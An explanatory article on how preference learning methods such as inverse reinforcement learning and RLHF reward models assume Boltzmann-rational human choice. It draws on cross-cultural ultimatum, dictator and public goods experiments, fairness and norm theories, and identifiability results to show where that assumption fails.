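# Cross-cultural economic experiments and the rationality assumption in preference learning

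## How preference learning models human choice

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people value from the choices they make. Engineers use it when they cannot write down a system's goal. A chess program's goal can be written as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody has a similar formula for a clean table, a good route to work or a helpful answer. The system therefore infers a reward function from human choices. This function assigns a number to outcomes or actions to represent what a person values. Inferring it requires an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. Most such systems assume that people tend to choose what they value most, with some random error.

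Experimental economists have tested assumptions about choice for decades, often by having people play simple games for real money. Since the late 1990s anthropologists have taken these games to foragers, herders and small farmers on several continents. Players there, like students in laboratories, often pass up money. Whether this is a problem for preference learning depends on what the games test, because "rational" has one meaning in machine learning and often another in discussions of the games.

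### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward function and the algorithm finds the behaviour that collects the most reward by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces IRL to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. An IRL algorithm starts with a record of what somebody did in various situations. It tries a reward function, predicts how a person with that function would act, and adjusts the function until the predictions match the record as closely as possible.

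The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. From these trips, they inferred how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without having to ask them. Recommendations based on the inferred function improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Economists have long done much the same under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants to infer the utility function (what machine learning calls a reward function) behind their choices. How accurate the inference must be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement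 Learning* that an engineer who only wants to imitate a driver can accept a wrong reward function if the imitation is good, but someone who wants to know what the driver cares about needs a correct one.

### Reward models for language models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process that lacks a reward. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the consequence is the longer text. Developers have to build the reward from human data, usually comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one.

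From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer and gives each output a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. The developers take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal state into a single number. The network scores both answers in a pair, and training penalizes it by

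penalty = −ln σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Reducing this penalty over thousands of pairs moves the scores towards the order that people gave. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

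RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a language model after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Developers use RLHF for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and one would expect people from different cultures to disagree about these.

### The Boltzmann formula

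IRL and reward modelling both need a human model, meaning an assumed link between what a person values and what the person does. (Skalse and Abate call it the behavioural model.) The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified:

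P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability that the person picks the worse one approaches zero.

Jeon and colleagues showed that many kinds of behaviour fit this formula. In a comparison, the options are the two answers shown. In a demonstration, which IRL learns from, the options are all the courses of action the person could have taken. Switching off a robot is also a choice, because the person could have let it continue.

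With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. When β is 1, its right-hand side is the σ in the reward model's penalty. A company that trains a reward model on comparisons therefore uses the same theory of human choice as an engineer who infers a driver's tastes from the trips the driver takes.

The formula also runs backwards. Suppose 100 annotators, people whose job is to compare answers, judge the same pair, and 80 prefer A. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Rearranging the two-option formula gives

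r(A) − r(B) = ln(4) / β = 1.39 / β

With β = 1, answer A is worth 1.39 points more than B. The same 80 votes imply a difference of 0.69 if the analyst assumes the annotators are more reliable (β = 2), and 2.77 if the analyst assumes they are careless (β = 0.5). The votes determine only the product of β and the difference. They also don't determine the overall level of the scores, since 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.39 and 100.

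The model still makes testable predictions. If 80 per cent also prefer B to a third answer C, the two score differences add up to 2.77, which gives odds of 16 to 1, so 94 per cent should prefer A to C. If only 60 per cent do, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that real preferences violate the assumption behind this sum and are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

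### Random error and shared error

Kang gives two derivations of the exponential. In the economists' version, the person always maximizes, but each option carries a small private bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see, drawn at random from a particular bell-like distribution. In the machine learning version, the person has no hidden bonuses and mixes choices on purpose, as if variety itself were worth something. Kang proves that under standard settings the two yield identical behaviour, so choice data cannot distinguish them. Jeon and colleagues add a third derivation, in which the person settles for options that are good enough on average. None of these derivations is evidence that people choose this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation whose merit is that it gives a simple penalty to train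 on.

The formula leaves out errors that people share. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that developers usually hold β fixed for all annotators and comparisons, which amounts to treating every departure from a person's true preference as uniform noise. Yet some departures lean in one direction. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that people respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Annotators may also reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

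In the earlier example, A won 80 of the 100 votes, but it could be the confident, wrong answer. Careless slips in both directions would pull the split towards 50–50 and shrink the estimated difference. A shared liking for confidence is worse because it gives the wrong answer a lead of 1.39 points, and more annotators of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise. This mismatch between the assumed model of human choice and how people really choose is called misspecification.

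### Four parts of a choice

Breaking a choice into parts helps locate a mismatch. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes an economist's model as a specification of preferences, beliefs and constraints, together with a notion of equilibrium. Constraints determine which options are available. Given those options, any observed choice has four parts: what the person values, what the person believes, the rule that turns values and beliefs into a choice, and random error.

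All four appear in the Boltzmann formula once outcomes are uncertain. The reward of an option then becomes an expected value:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · Σ p(x | c) · u(x))

The utility u(x) is how much the person values outcome x. The probability p(x | c) is how likely the person believes x to be after choosing c. In the model, the person favours options with high expected utility, and β sets the amount of error in their choices.

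Suppose a driver leaves an empty motorway for a slow coastal road. The driver may like the sea, which is a value, or wrongly think the motorway is jammed, which is a belief. The driver may also be following a habit, taking the road that served well last year without weighing the options, which is a decision rule other than maximizing. Or the driver may have missed the turning, which is an error. An algorithm that assumes accurate beliefs, the maximizing rule and a little noise can attribute a regular detour only to the driver's values, so it will infer that the driver likes the sea.

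The same goes for people who judge text. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem from psychology. Subjects read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and an active feminist. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An annotator who marks the second answer as better has a mistaken belief about probability, but a reward model trained on that label learns the mistake as a preference.

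### Two meanings of "rational"

In the first meaning, people are rational if their choices consistently maximize some utility function, no matter which one. Tan and colleagues recall the theorems behind this usage, the best known of which is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. These theorems prove that a utility function can represent any preferences that obey certain axioms of consistency. The axioms do not require people to be selfish or to value money, so someone who always gives away half of every paycheck can satisfy them all.

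In the second meaning, people are rational if they maximize their own money. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, call this the selfishness axiom, the assumption that individuals seek to maximize their own material gains and expect others to do the same. For people who dislike risk, they apply the axiom to the expected utility of those gains. Of the four parts, the axiom fixes the value (one's own gain) and a belief (that others seek their own gain too). The textbook predictions add a maximizing rule and assume no error.

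Preference learning assumes that people choose consistently with their preferences, with some noise. The best-known economic experiments test whether people are self-interested, which is a different meaning of rationality. Someone who steadily gives money away is consistent but unselfish, while a gambler who wants only money and chases losses is selfish but inconsistent. Henrich and colleagues warn against conflating the two meanings. They write that economists who model behaviour through preferences, beliefs and constraints have often assumed self-interest, but that nothing in the approach requires it, and that a person's preferences can include fairness or sympathy as well as pleasure and security. An unselfish choice in a game is therefore not, by itself, evidence against Boltzmann rationality.

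### Three games and their selfish predictions

Henrich and colleagues used three games, each played once between anonymous people for at least a day's local wages.

The ultimatum game has two players and a sum of money, say ten coins. The proposer offers some of the coins to the responder, who knows the total. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, because one coin is better than none. A selfish proposer who expects this will offer only one coin.

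In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse what the first decides to give. The selfishness axiom predicts a gift of zero. Since the second player cannot retaliate, the gift does not depend on the dictator's guesses about how that player will respond, so it is better evidence of the dictator's values than an ultimatum offer is.

In the public goods game, each player's interest conflicts with the group's. Four players might start with ten coins each and secretly put any number into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by half and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each coin contributed becomes 1.5 coins, but the contributor gets back only 0.375, so the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 15 coins. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If one player contributes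 nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 21.25 coins and the others with 11.25 each. In a second version, players withdraw coins from a full fund, and the selfish choice is to take as many as the rules allow.

Beliefs about other people matter to a selfish player in only one of these roles, that of the ultimatum proposer. A generous offer may come from a generous person or from a greedy one who fears a refusal. The responder's decision is easier to read. Students refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time, according to Henrich and colleagues, and in the Boltzmann formula a 50–50 split means that accepting and refusing are worth the same. If reward were money alone, no β above zero could produce that, because two coins are worth more than none. Let the reward include a dislike of unfair treatment, and the formula accommodates the refusals easily. (Half the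 students might also refuse every time and the other half never, which pooled data cannot rule out.)

### Why students were not enough

Before the late 1990s, almost all the players were university students. Researchers had run the ultimatum game with students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta, and found little difference between the cities. Henrich and colleagues thought the similar results might reflect something universal in people, or might only show that students everywhere lead fairly similar lives compared with the full range of human societies. Testing more students could not show which explanation was right.

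The first sign of a problem came in 1996, when the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, played the games much less generously than students had anywhere. Some researchers suspected the result was a fluke of the experiment. To check, twelve field researchers ran the games in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries.

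## Fairness and reciprocity as utility functions and as norms

To interpret what players did in those fifteen societies, economists need a theory of why people turn down money or give it away. The simplest theory includes other people's payoffs in a person's utility function. Other theories add beliefs about what people intend, or explain fair behaviour as obedience to social norms. The choice between them matters for preference learning because each requires different inputs to the reward function.

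### Disliking unequal payoffs

The best-known formula dates from 1999. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assumed that some people dislike having less than others and also dislike having more, though usually not as strongly. For two players, utility is

U = own payoff − α · max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − δ · max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

The weight α applies when the person is behind, and δ applies when the person is ahead. (Fehr and Schmidt write β for δ; the new letter avoids confusion with the rationality parameter.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that δ is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. For a selfish person, both weights are zero. Someone with δ = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, because giving it away costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two.

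If a responder in the ultimatum game is offered two coins out of ten, accepting leaves the responder six coins behind the proposer and is worth 2 − 6α. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder refuses when α is above one third. More generally, the responder refuses any share below α / (1 + 2α). This threshold is 30 per cent for α = 0.75 and is always below half, however large α is.

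The Boltzmann formula can use these utilities directly. With β = 1 per coin, a responder with α = 0.5 values acceptance at −1 and refuses 73 per cent of the time. One with α = 0.2 values it at 0.8 and refuses 31 per cent of the time. A responder with α = 1/3 refuses half the time, which is close to the students' refusal rate. Fehr and Schmidt stress that they keep the assumption of rationality and drop only the assumption that everyone is selfish.

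The same people can look entirely selfish in a different setting. In a market game that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers each made an offer to a single responder, who could accept or refuse the highest one. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting nearly the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens whatever the players' α and δ. A fair-minded proposer can't prevent an unequal result by offering less, since a rival will win instead, and so has reason to outbid the others. This creates an identifiability problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because every pair of fairness weights fits the data from such a market equally well, and more data wouldn't help determine whether the traders care about fairness.

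The formula fails in the dictator game, where it predicts that people with δ above 0.5 give half and everyone else gives nothing. When Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran the game, about 60 per cent of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest fixing this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the gap itself.

### The dispute over the weights

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticized this work in 2010, extending a pamphlet that Shaked had circulated in 2005. They objected that selfishness is a special case of the formula, with both weights at zero, so an economist who picks the weights after seeing the data can never fit the data worse than the selfish theory does. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had not estimated the weights statistically.

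Fehr and Schmidt chose the parameter values by hand. To match results from the ultimatum game, they assumed that 30 per cent of people have α = 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. For δ they assumed values of 0, 0.25 and 0.6, with 40 per cent of people at 0.6. They then applied the same distribution to other games. In a typical public goods game with four players, cooperation requires all four to have the high δ, which happens in 2.6 per cent of groups. Nearly everyone should therefore contribute nothing by the end, and 73 per cent of players did so across the experiments they reviewed. If players can pay to punish each other, the distribution implies that 61 per cent of groups can sustain full cooperation, and about 80 per cent of players cooperated fully.

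The 61 per cent figure depends on how strongly the two weights are correlated, because a player needs both a high α and a high δ to enforce cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the correlation was perfect, but Binmore and Shaked pointed out that the data did not support this assumption.

Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in the same issue, and Binmore and Shaked answered with a rejoinder. The best defence is in the original article, which took the weights from one game and used them to make predictions about others. Fehr and Schmidt called that comparison "rather crude" and proposed a stricter test, which would estimate each person's weights in one game and then predict the same person's choices in another. Economists have since made formal estimates of the weights, with conflicting results. Some find δ larger than α, contrary to the theory, and others find an average α much smaller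 than Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The 1999 weights are therefore not a reliable measure of how much people care about fairness.

### Testing whether generosity is consistent

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked whether any utility function could account for a person's gifts, so they did not have to choose a particular formula.

GARP stands for the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Someone who picks A when B was affordable reveals a preference for A over B. If a person's choices rank A above B, either directly or through a chain of such preferences, GARP forbids them from picking B when they could have bought A with money to spare. Given simple budgets like those in the experiment, choices satisfy the axiom exactly when someone maximizing a well-behaved utility function could have made them.

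The subjects, 176 students from economics courses, each played a series of dictator games in which the price of generosity varied. In one decision, a student divided 60 tokens that were worth one point each if kept and two points each if passed to an anonymous recipient. In another, the values were reversed. Each point was worth ten cents. Most students made eight decisions and 34 made eleven, and the experimenters picked one at random to carry out.

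A student might keep all 60 tokens when each is worth one point if kept and two if passed to a recipient. This yields 60 points for the student and none for the recipient (60–0). Passing 30 tokens would have given the recipient 60 points and still left the student 30, so the choice ranks 60–0 above 0–60. The same student might pass all 60 tokens when each is worth two points if kept and one if passed, which yields 0–60. Keeping 30 tokens would have given the student 60 points and still left the recipient 30, so this choice ranks 0–60 above 60–0. No utility function fits both choices, because they rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders.

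Of the 176 students, 158 (90 per cent) never violated the axioms. Another 14 would have been consistent after a vanishingly small change to their choices. Only three committed violations that Andreoni and Miller considered serious, so they report that over 98 per cent of students acted consistently with utility maximization. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because when they simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent broke the axioms over eight decisions and 95 per cent did so over eleven.

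The students also responded to the price of giving. They passed an average of 19.4 tokens out of 60 when a token was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver, and 12.7 when it was worth half as much. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment, Eckel (2021) likens this to how consumers respond to prices.

Generosity can therefore be rational in the sense that preference learning requires. Forty students kept everything every time, 25 always equalized the payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whichever person would earn more from them. The rest were close to one of these patterns. An algorithm that takes the recipient's payoff as an input could represent nearly all of these students, but it would need a different reward function for each type, because a single function fitted to the whole group would describe few of its members well.

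Another part of the experiment tests Fehr and Schmidt's weights. The 34 students who made eleven decisions were also given fixed numbers of tokens for themselves and another student, and chose a value for each token from 0 to 10 cents. In the most unequal case, the chooser had 10 tokens and the other student had 130. At ten cents the chooser would earn $1 and the other student $13, and at zero neither would earn anything. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, anyone with α above one twelfth should choose zero, and by their distribution that is 70 per cent of people. Seven of the 34 students chose less than ten cents in this case, and only one chose zero in any case.

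### Kindness and the alternatives

People tolerate a gap of $12 here but refuse a gap of six coins in the ultimatum game, possibly because nobody in Andreoni and Miller's experiment had treated the chooser badly. The experimenters had handed out the tokens, whereas a low ultimatum offer comes from a person who could have offered more.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, built a model of reciprocity on this idea. In the model, people will pay to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. To measure kindness, Rabin looks at the payoffs a person could have given the other player. The midpoint between the highest and the lowest is the fair payoff, leaving out options that waste money. Then

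kindness = (payoff given − fair payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

Suppose a proposer offers two coins out of ten, and the only alternative was an even split. The proposer could have given five or two, so the fair payoff is the midpoint, 3.5, and the kindness of the offer is (2 − 3.5) / (5 − 2) = −0.5. If the only alternative was instead to keep all ten, the fair payoff is 1, and the kindness of the same offer is (2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = +0.5.

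A player's utility in the model is

U = own material payoff + other's kindness · (1 + own kindness)

Say that each coin adds 0.2 to the material payoff, and that the responder thinks the proposer expected acceptance. Accepting has a kindness of 0 towards the proposer, and refusing, which costs the proposer everything, has a kindness of −1. If the alternative was an even split, accepting is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses. If the alternative was for the proposer to keep everything, accepting is worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and refusing is still worth 0, so the responder gladly accepts. (Once a coin is worth more than 0.25, the responder accepts in both cases. Rabin intended fairness to matter less as the stakes rise.)

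A reward function defined only on outcomes assigns one number to the 8–2 split and one to the 0–0 result of a refusal, so it must rank them the same way in both situations. Adding a dislike of inequality doesn't help, because the 8–2 split has a gap of six coins both times.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders refused identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. In a separate experiment, the same economists varied the effect of a refusal. Under the usual rule, a refusal wiped out both payoffs, and responders refused 56 per cent of 8–2 offers. When a refusal instead took two units from each player, leaving the gap unchanged, they still refused 19 per cent. If responders cared only about reducing inequality, they would have refused none of the offers in the second version. The drop in refusals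 suggests that inequality matters too, although refusing also did the proposer less damage.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An engineer could handle the 8–2 example by adding the options the proposer didn't choose to the inputs of the reward function. That would not capture all of Rabin's model, because his measure of kindness also depends on people's beliefs.

Rabin's example is a couple who want to spend the evening together. One prefers the opera and the other prefers boxing, and the boxing fan goes to the boxing. If the opera lover thinks the fan expected them to meet there, the choice doesn't seem hostile, and the opera lover goes along. But the opera lover may think the fan expected them to meet at the opera and went to the boxing anyway, spoiling the evening for both. If the stakes are small enough, the opera lover would then rather sit alone at the opera than give in. The options, the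 payoffs and the fan's action are the same in both cases, but the opera lover's preference reverses. Rabin points out that no assignment of payoffs to actions can produce both preferences.

Modelling intentions is more realistic, but it has drawbacks. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but they left them out of their formula because the mathematics is much harder and Rabin's version covers only two players. Rabin's model often allows both a friendly outcome and a hostile one, each sustained by the players' expectations, so it is hard to predict which will occur. It also cannot explain gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient has done nothing to earn kindness.

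Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, therefore combined the two approaches by making perceived kindness depend on both the distribution of payoffs and the intentions behind it. The details remain unsettled. *Reciprocity Models Revisited* (Hinz and Nicklisch, 2015) tested the two most established reciprocity models on nearly 500 people in twelve small ultimatum games and found that behaviour differed substantially from the predictions of both.

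### Following a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers a rival account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), in which people follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. If either expectation disappears, they may ignore the norm without regret. On this account, a dictator who gives away half the money may not particularly want the recipient to be better off.

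Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, put norms into a utility function in 2013:

u(a) = V(money from a) + γ · N(a)

Here N(a) is how appropriate people collectively consider action a, from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the person cares about appropriateness. The rating applies to the action itself, so two actions with the same financial result can have different ratings.

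Krupka and Weber compared the ordinary dictator game with a "bully" version, in which both players start with $5 and the dictator may take the other's money. The dictator can end up with all $10 in either game. Suppose a dictator values money at face value and gives social appropriateness a weight of γ = 3. In this invented example, an even split has an appropriateness rating of 0.9 in both games, while keeping everything rates −0.6 in the ordinary game and taking the other player's $5 rates −0.9 in the bully game. An even split is then worth 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 in both games, but ending up with all the money is worth 8.2 in the ordinary game and 7.3 in the bully game. The dictator therefore keeps everything in the ordinary game and shares equally in the bully game, although both games offer the same final payoffs.

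### Measuring norms separately from choices

Krupka and Weber measured the norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because inferring it from that behaviour would make the theory circular. One group of people read a description of the game and rated every possible action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earned money for matching other people's answers, which gave them a reason to report what they thought the shared view was, even if they privately disagreed. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict the choices of another group.

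Differences in these ratings accounted for almost all of the change in behaviour between several versions of the dictator game. People were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate, and this figure stayed fairly constant between experiments. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties gave similar ratings.

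The method partly addresses the complaint that economists fit utility functions after the fact. Researchers still estimate γ from choices, but the ratings come from people who made no choices in the game. But the theory does not restrict how norms may differ between settings or populations, so researchers have to collect new ratings for each new setting or population.

The accounts make different predictions when the situation changes in ways that leave the payoffs from each possible decision alone:

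| Change | Inequity aversion | Reciprocity | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ultimatum proposer could have made a fairer offer | No effect on refusals | More refusals | Depends on how people rate a refusal |
| Dictators learn that most others gave nothing | No effect | No effect | Smaller gifts, in Bicchieri's theory |
| Dictators take money instead of withholding it | No effect | No effect | Recipients end up with more, if people rate taking as worse |

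In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested the effect of expectations by telling dictators what other dictators had done or had thought right. When the two messages conflicted, the dictators' gifts followed what they expected others to do. What they thought others approved of did not significantly affect their gifts once the researchers controlled for those expectations. This also poses a problem for Krupka and Weber's formula, which represents norms only by what people approve of.

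### What a reward function needs as input

A standard reward function can hold altruism, jealousy and the dislike of inequality, provided that other people's payoffs are among its inputs. It can also hold the norms that Krupka and Weber measure. They estimated their formula with a conditional logit model, which is the Boltzmann formula under its statistical name. The inputs must then describe the action itself, including whether it counts as giving or taking, and they must include ratings from the population concerned. (Whether a machine should learn the norm in place of the preference is a separate question.)

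To model reciprocity, the algorithm also needs data on what the other person did and what they could have done instead. An engineer can record both and treat them as part of the choice situation. Beliefs are harder to include because a record of behaviour does not contain them. For example, Rabin's opera lover acts on a guess about what someone else expected, and Bicchieri's norm follower acts on a guess about what everyone else does.

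A player in a dictator game might give away half the money on Monday, hear that evening that all the other dictators kept everything, and give nothing on Tuesday. An algorithm given only the payoffs has one example of each choice, so its best estimate under the Boltzmann formula is that the player values the two splits equally. Yet the player may have had no doubt on either day.

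## What can be inferred when the human model is wrong

If a player in a dictator game gives half on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, more data would not settle what the player values. An algorithm could have data on what the player would do in every possible situation and still be unable to determine whether the player likes sharing or only follows a norm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate later worked out how wrong a human model can be before the inferred values are wrong too.

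### Splitting behaviour into values and a choice rule

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume that the algorithm knows π perfectly, so any failure to infer R cannot be due to a shortage of data.

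For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Take a responder in the ultimatum game who accepts every offer. The obvious explanation is that the responder wants money, but three stranger ones fit just as well:

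- The responder is a perfect maximizer who gets a reward of 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing, whatever the offer.
- The responder is a perfect minimizer who gets −1 for accepting and 0 for refusing, and always picks the worse option.
- The responder has no preferences and follows the fixed rule "accept".

These explanations matter when a machine acts for the responder. If the responder wants money, the machine should bargain for a larger share. It should accept any offer on behalf of the maximizer and refuse every offer on behalf of the minimizer. If the responder has no preferences, the machine has no reason to do anything in particular.

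A machine that doesn't know which explanation is right cannot guarantee a low loss by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if the rewards for accepting and refusing can each be anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2. Flipping a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

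### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. No pair that explains the policy can be much shorter than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. Each of the three strange explanations takes only slightly more code than the policy itself, so all three are close to the minimum. (This assumes a reasonable programming language. A contrived one could have a one-character name for the true pair.)

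If (p, R) explains the behaviour, −R also explains it when paired with a planner that does the opposite of p. The program for this second pair is longer only by the code for two minus signs.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the three strange explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes them, but it allows mixed explanations, in which a person maximizes reward in some situations and follows a fixed rule in the rest.

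Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the strange ones. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The blog post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does.

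This argument is weaker than the proofs. Every pair, including the strange ones, contains more information than the behaviour it generates. If people pursue goals with various biases, a long description of those goals and biases could still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. But the sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture, so simplicity cannot distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid.

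Preference learning avoids this problem by making assumptions. Setting the rationality parameter β above zero, for instance, rules out the minimizer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because nobody can deduce them from observation alone. People also make them whenever they judge that someone acted against their own interests. These judgments often agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An engineer who relies on one culture's idea of a mistake may therefore infer the wrong preferences for people from another.

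### When two reward functions count as the same

The usual approach is to assume a human model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what this achieves. In their framework, a person has a true reward function R* and chooses according to some rule g. The algorithm assumes a rule f instead. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R′ that would produce the observed behaviour if f were correct:

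f(R′) = g(R*)

The inferred R′ need not equal R* to be useful. Under a lenient standard, the two need only have the same best policies. Under a stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order, including policies that randomize. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0. Choosing B is better than tossing a coin between A and C, which is worth 1.5 on average. If B were worth 1, the coin toss would be better, even though the ranking of the three options would be unchanged. The stricter standard therefore also requires R′ to match R* in the relative sizes of the differences between options.

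Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes:

- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like counting in cents instead of euros.
- **Potential shaping** gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward of each step. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Over a whole course of action these additions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where the person started.
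- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. If two outcomes are equally likely, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same effect as 5 and 5.

Skalse and Abate also prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution, so the algorithm meets even the strict standard if the human model is right. Kang shows a similar result in economics, where behaviour determines the reward up to a potential for each situation. Analysts can choose one candidate by convention, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does, but the convention is not evidence about the person.

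The remaining ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. If the chance of the first outcome in the last example rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the average of rewards of 10 and 0 rises from 5 to 9, while rewards of 5 and 5 still average 5. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the chances of outcomes, however small, every reward function has alternatives that fit the old behaviour perfectly but rank policies very differently in the new environment.

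### What each human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate define a human model f as robust to an actual choice rule g if f(R′) = g(R*) always implies that R′ and R* are equivalent. They also require that f and g differ, that the person never do anything that is impossible under f, and that inference with f yield an equivalent answer when f is correct.

Their central lemma makes robustness easier to picture. The model tolerates g exactly when a person with any reward function R behaves just as f predicts for a harmlessly altered version of R. They use it to find what the three standard models tolerate:

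| Assumed model | Best policies are still correct | Full ranking is still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | If the person fits the model with a different weight on randomness |

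The optimal model assumes that people never make mistakes. Suppose a responder faces the same offer 100 times, accepts it 99 times and refuses once by accident. In the version that Skalse and Abate analyse, a person takes an action only if it is among the best available, so the algorithm infers that the responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Even when people make no errors, the model reveals little, because somebody who always picks A never shows how they rank B against C.

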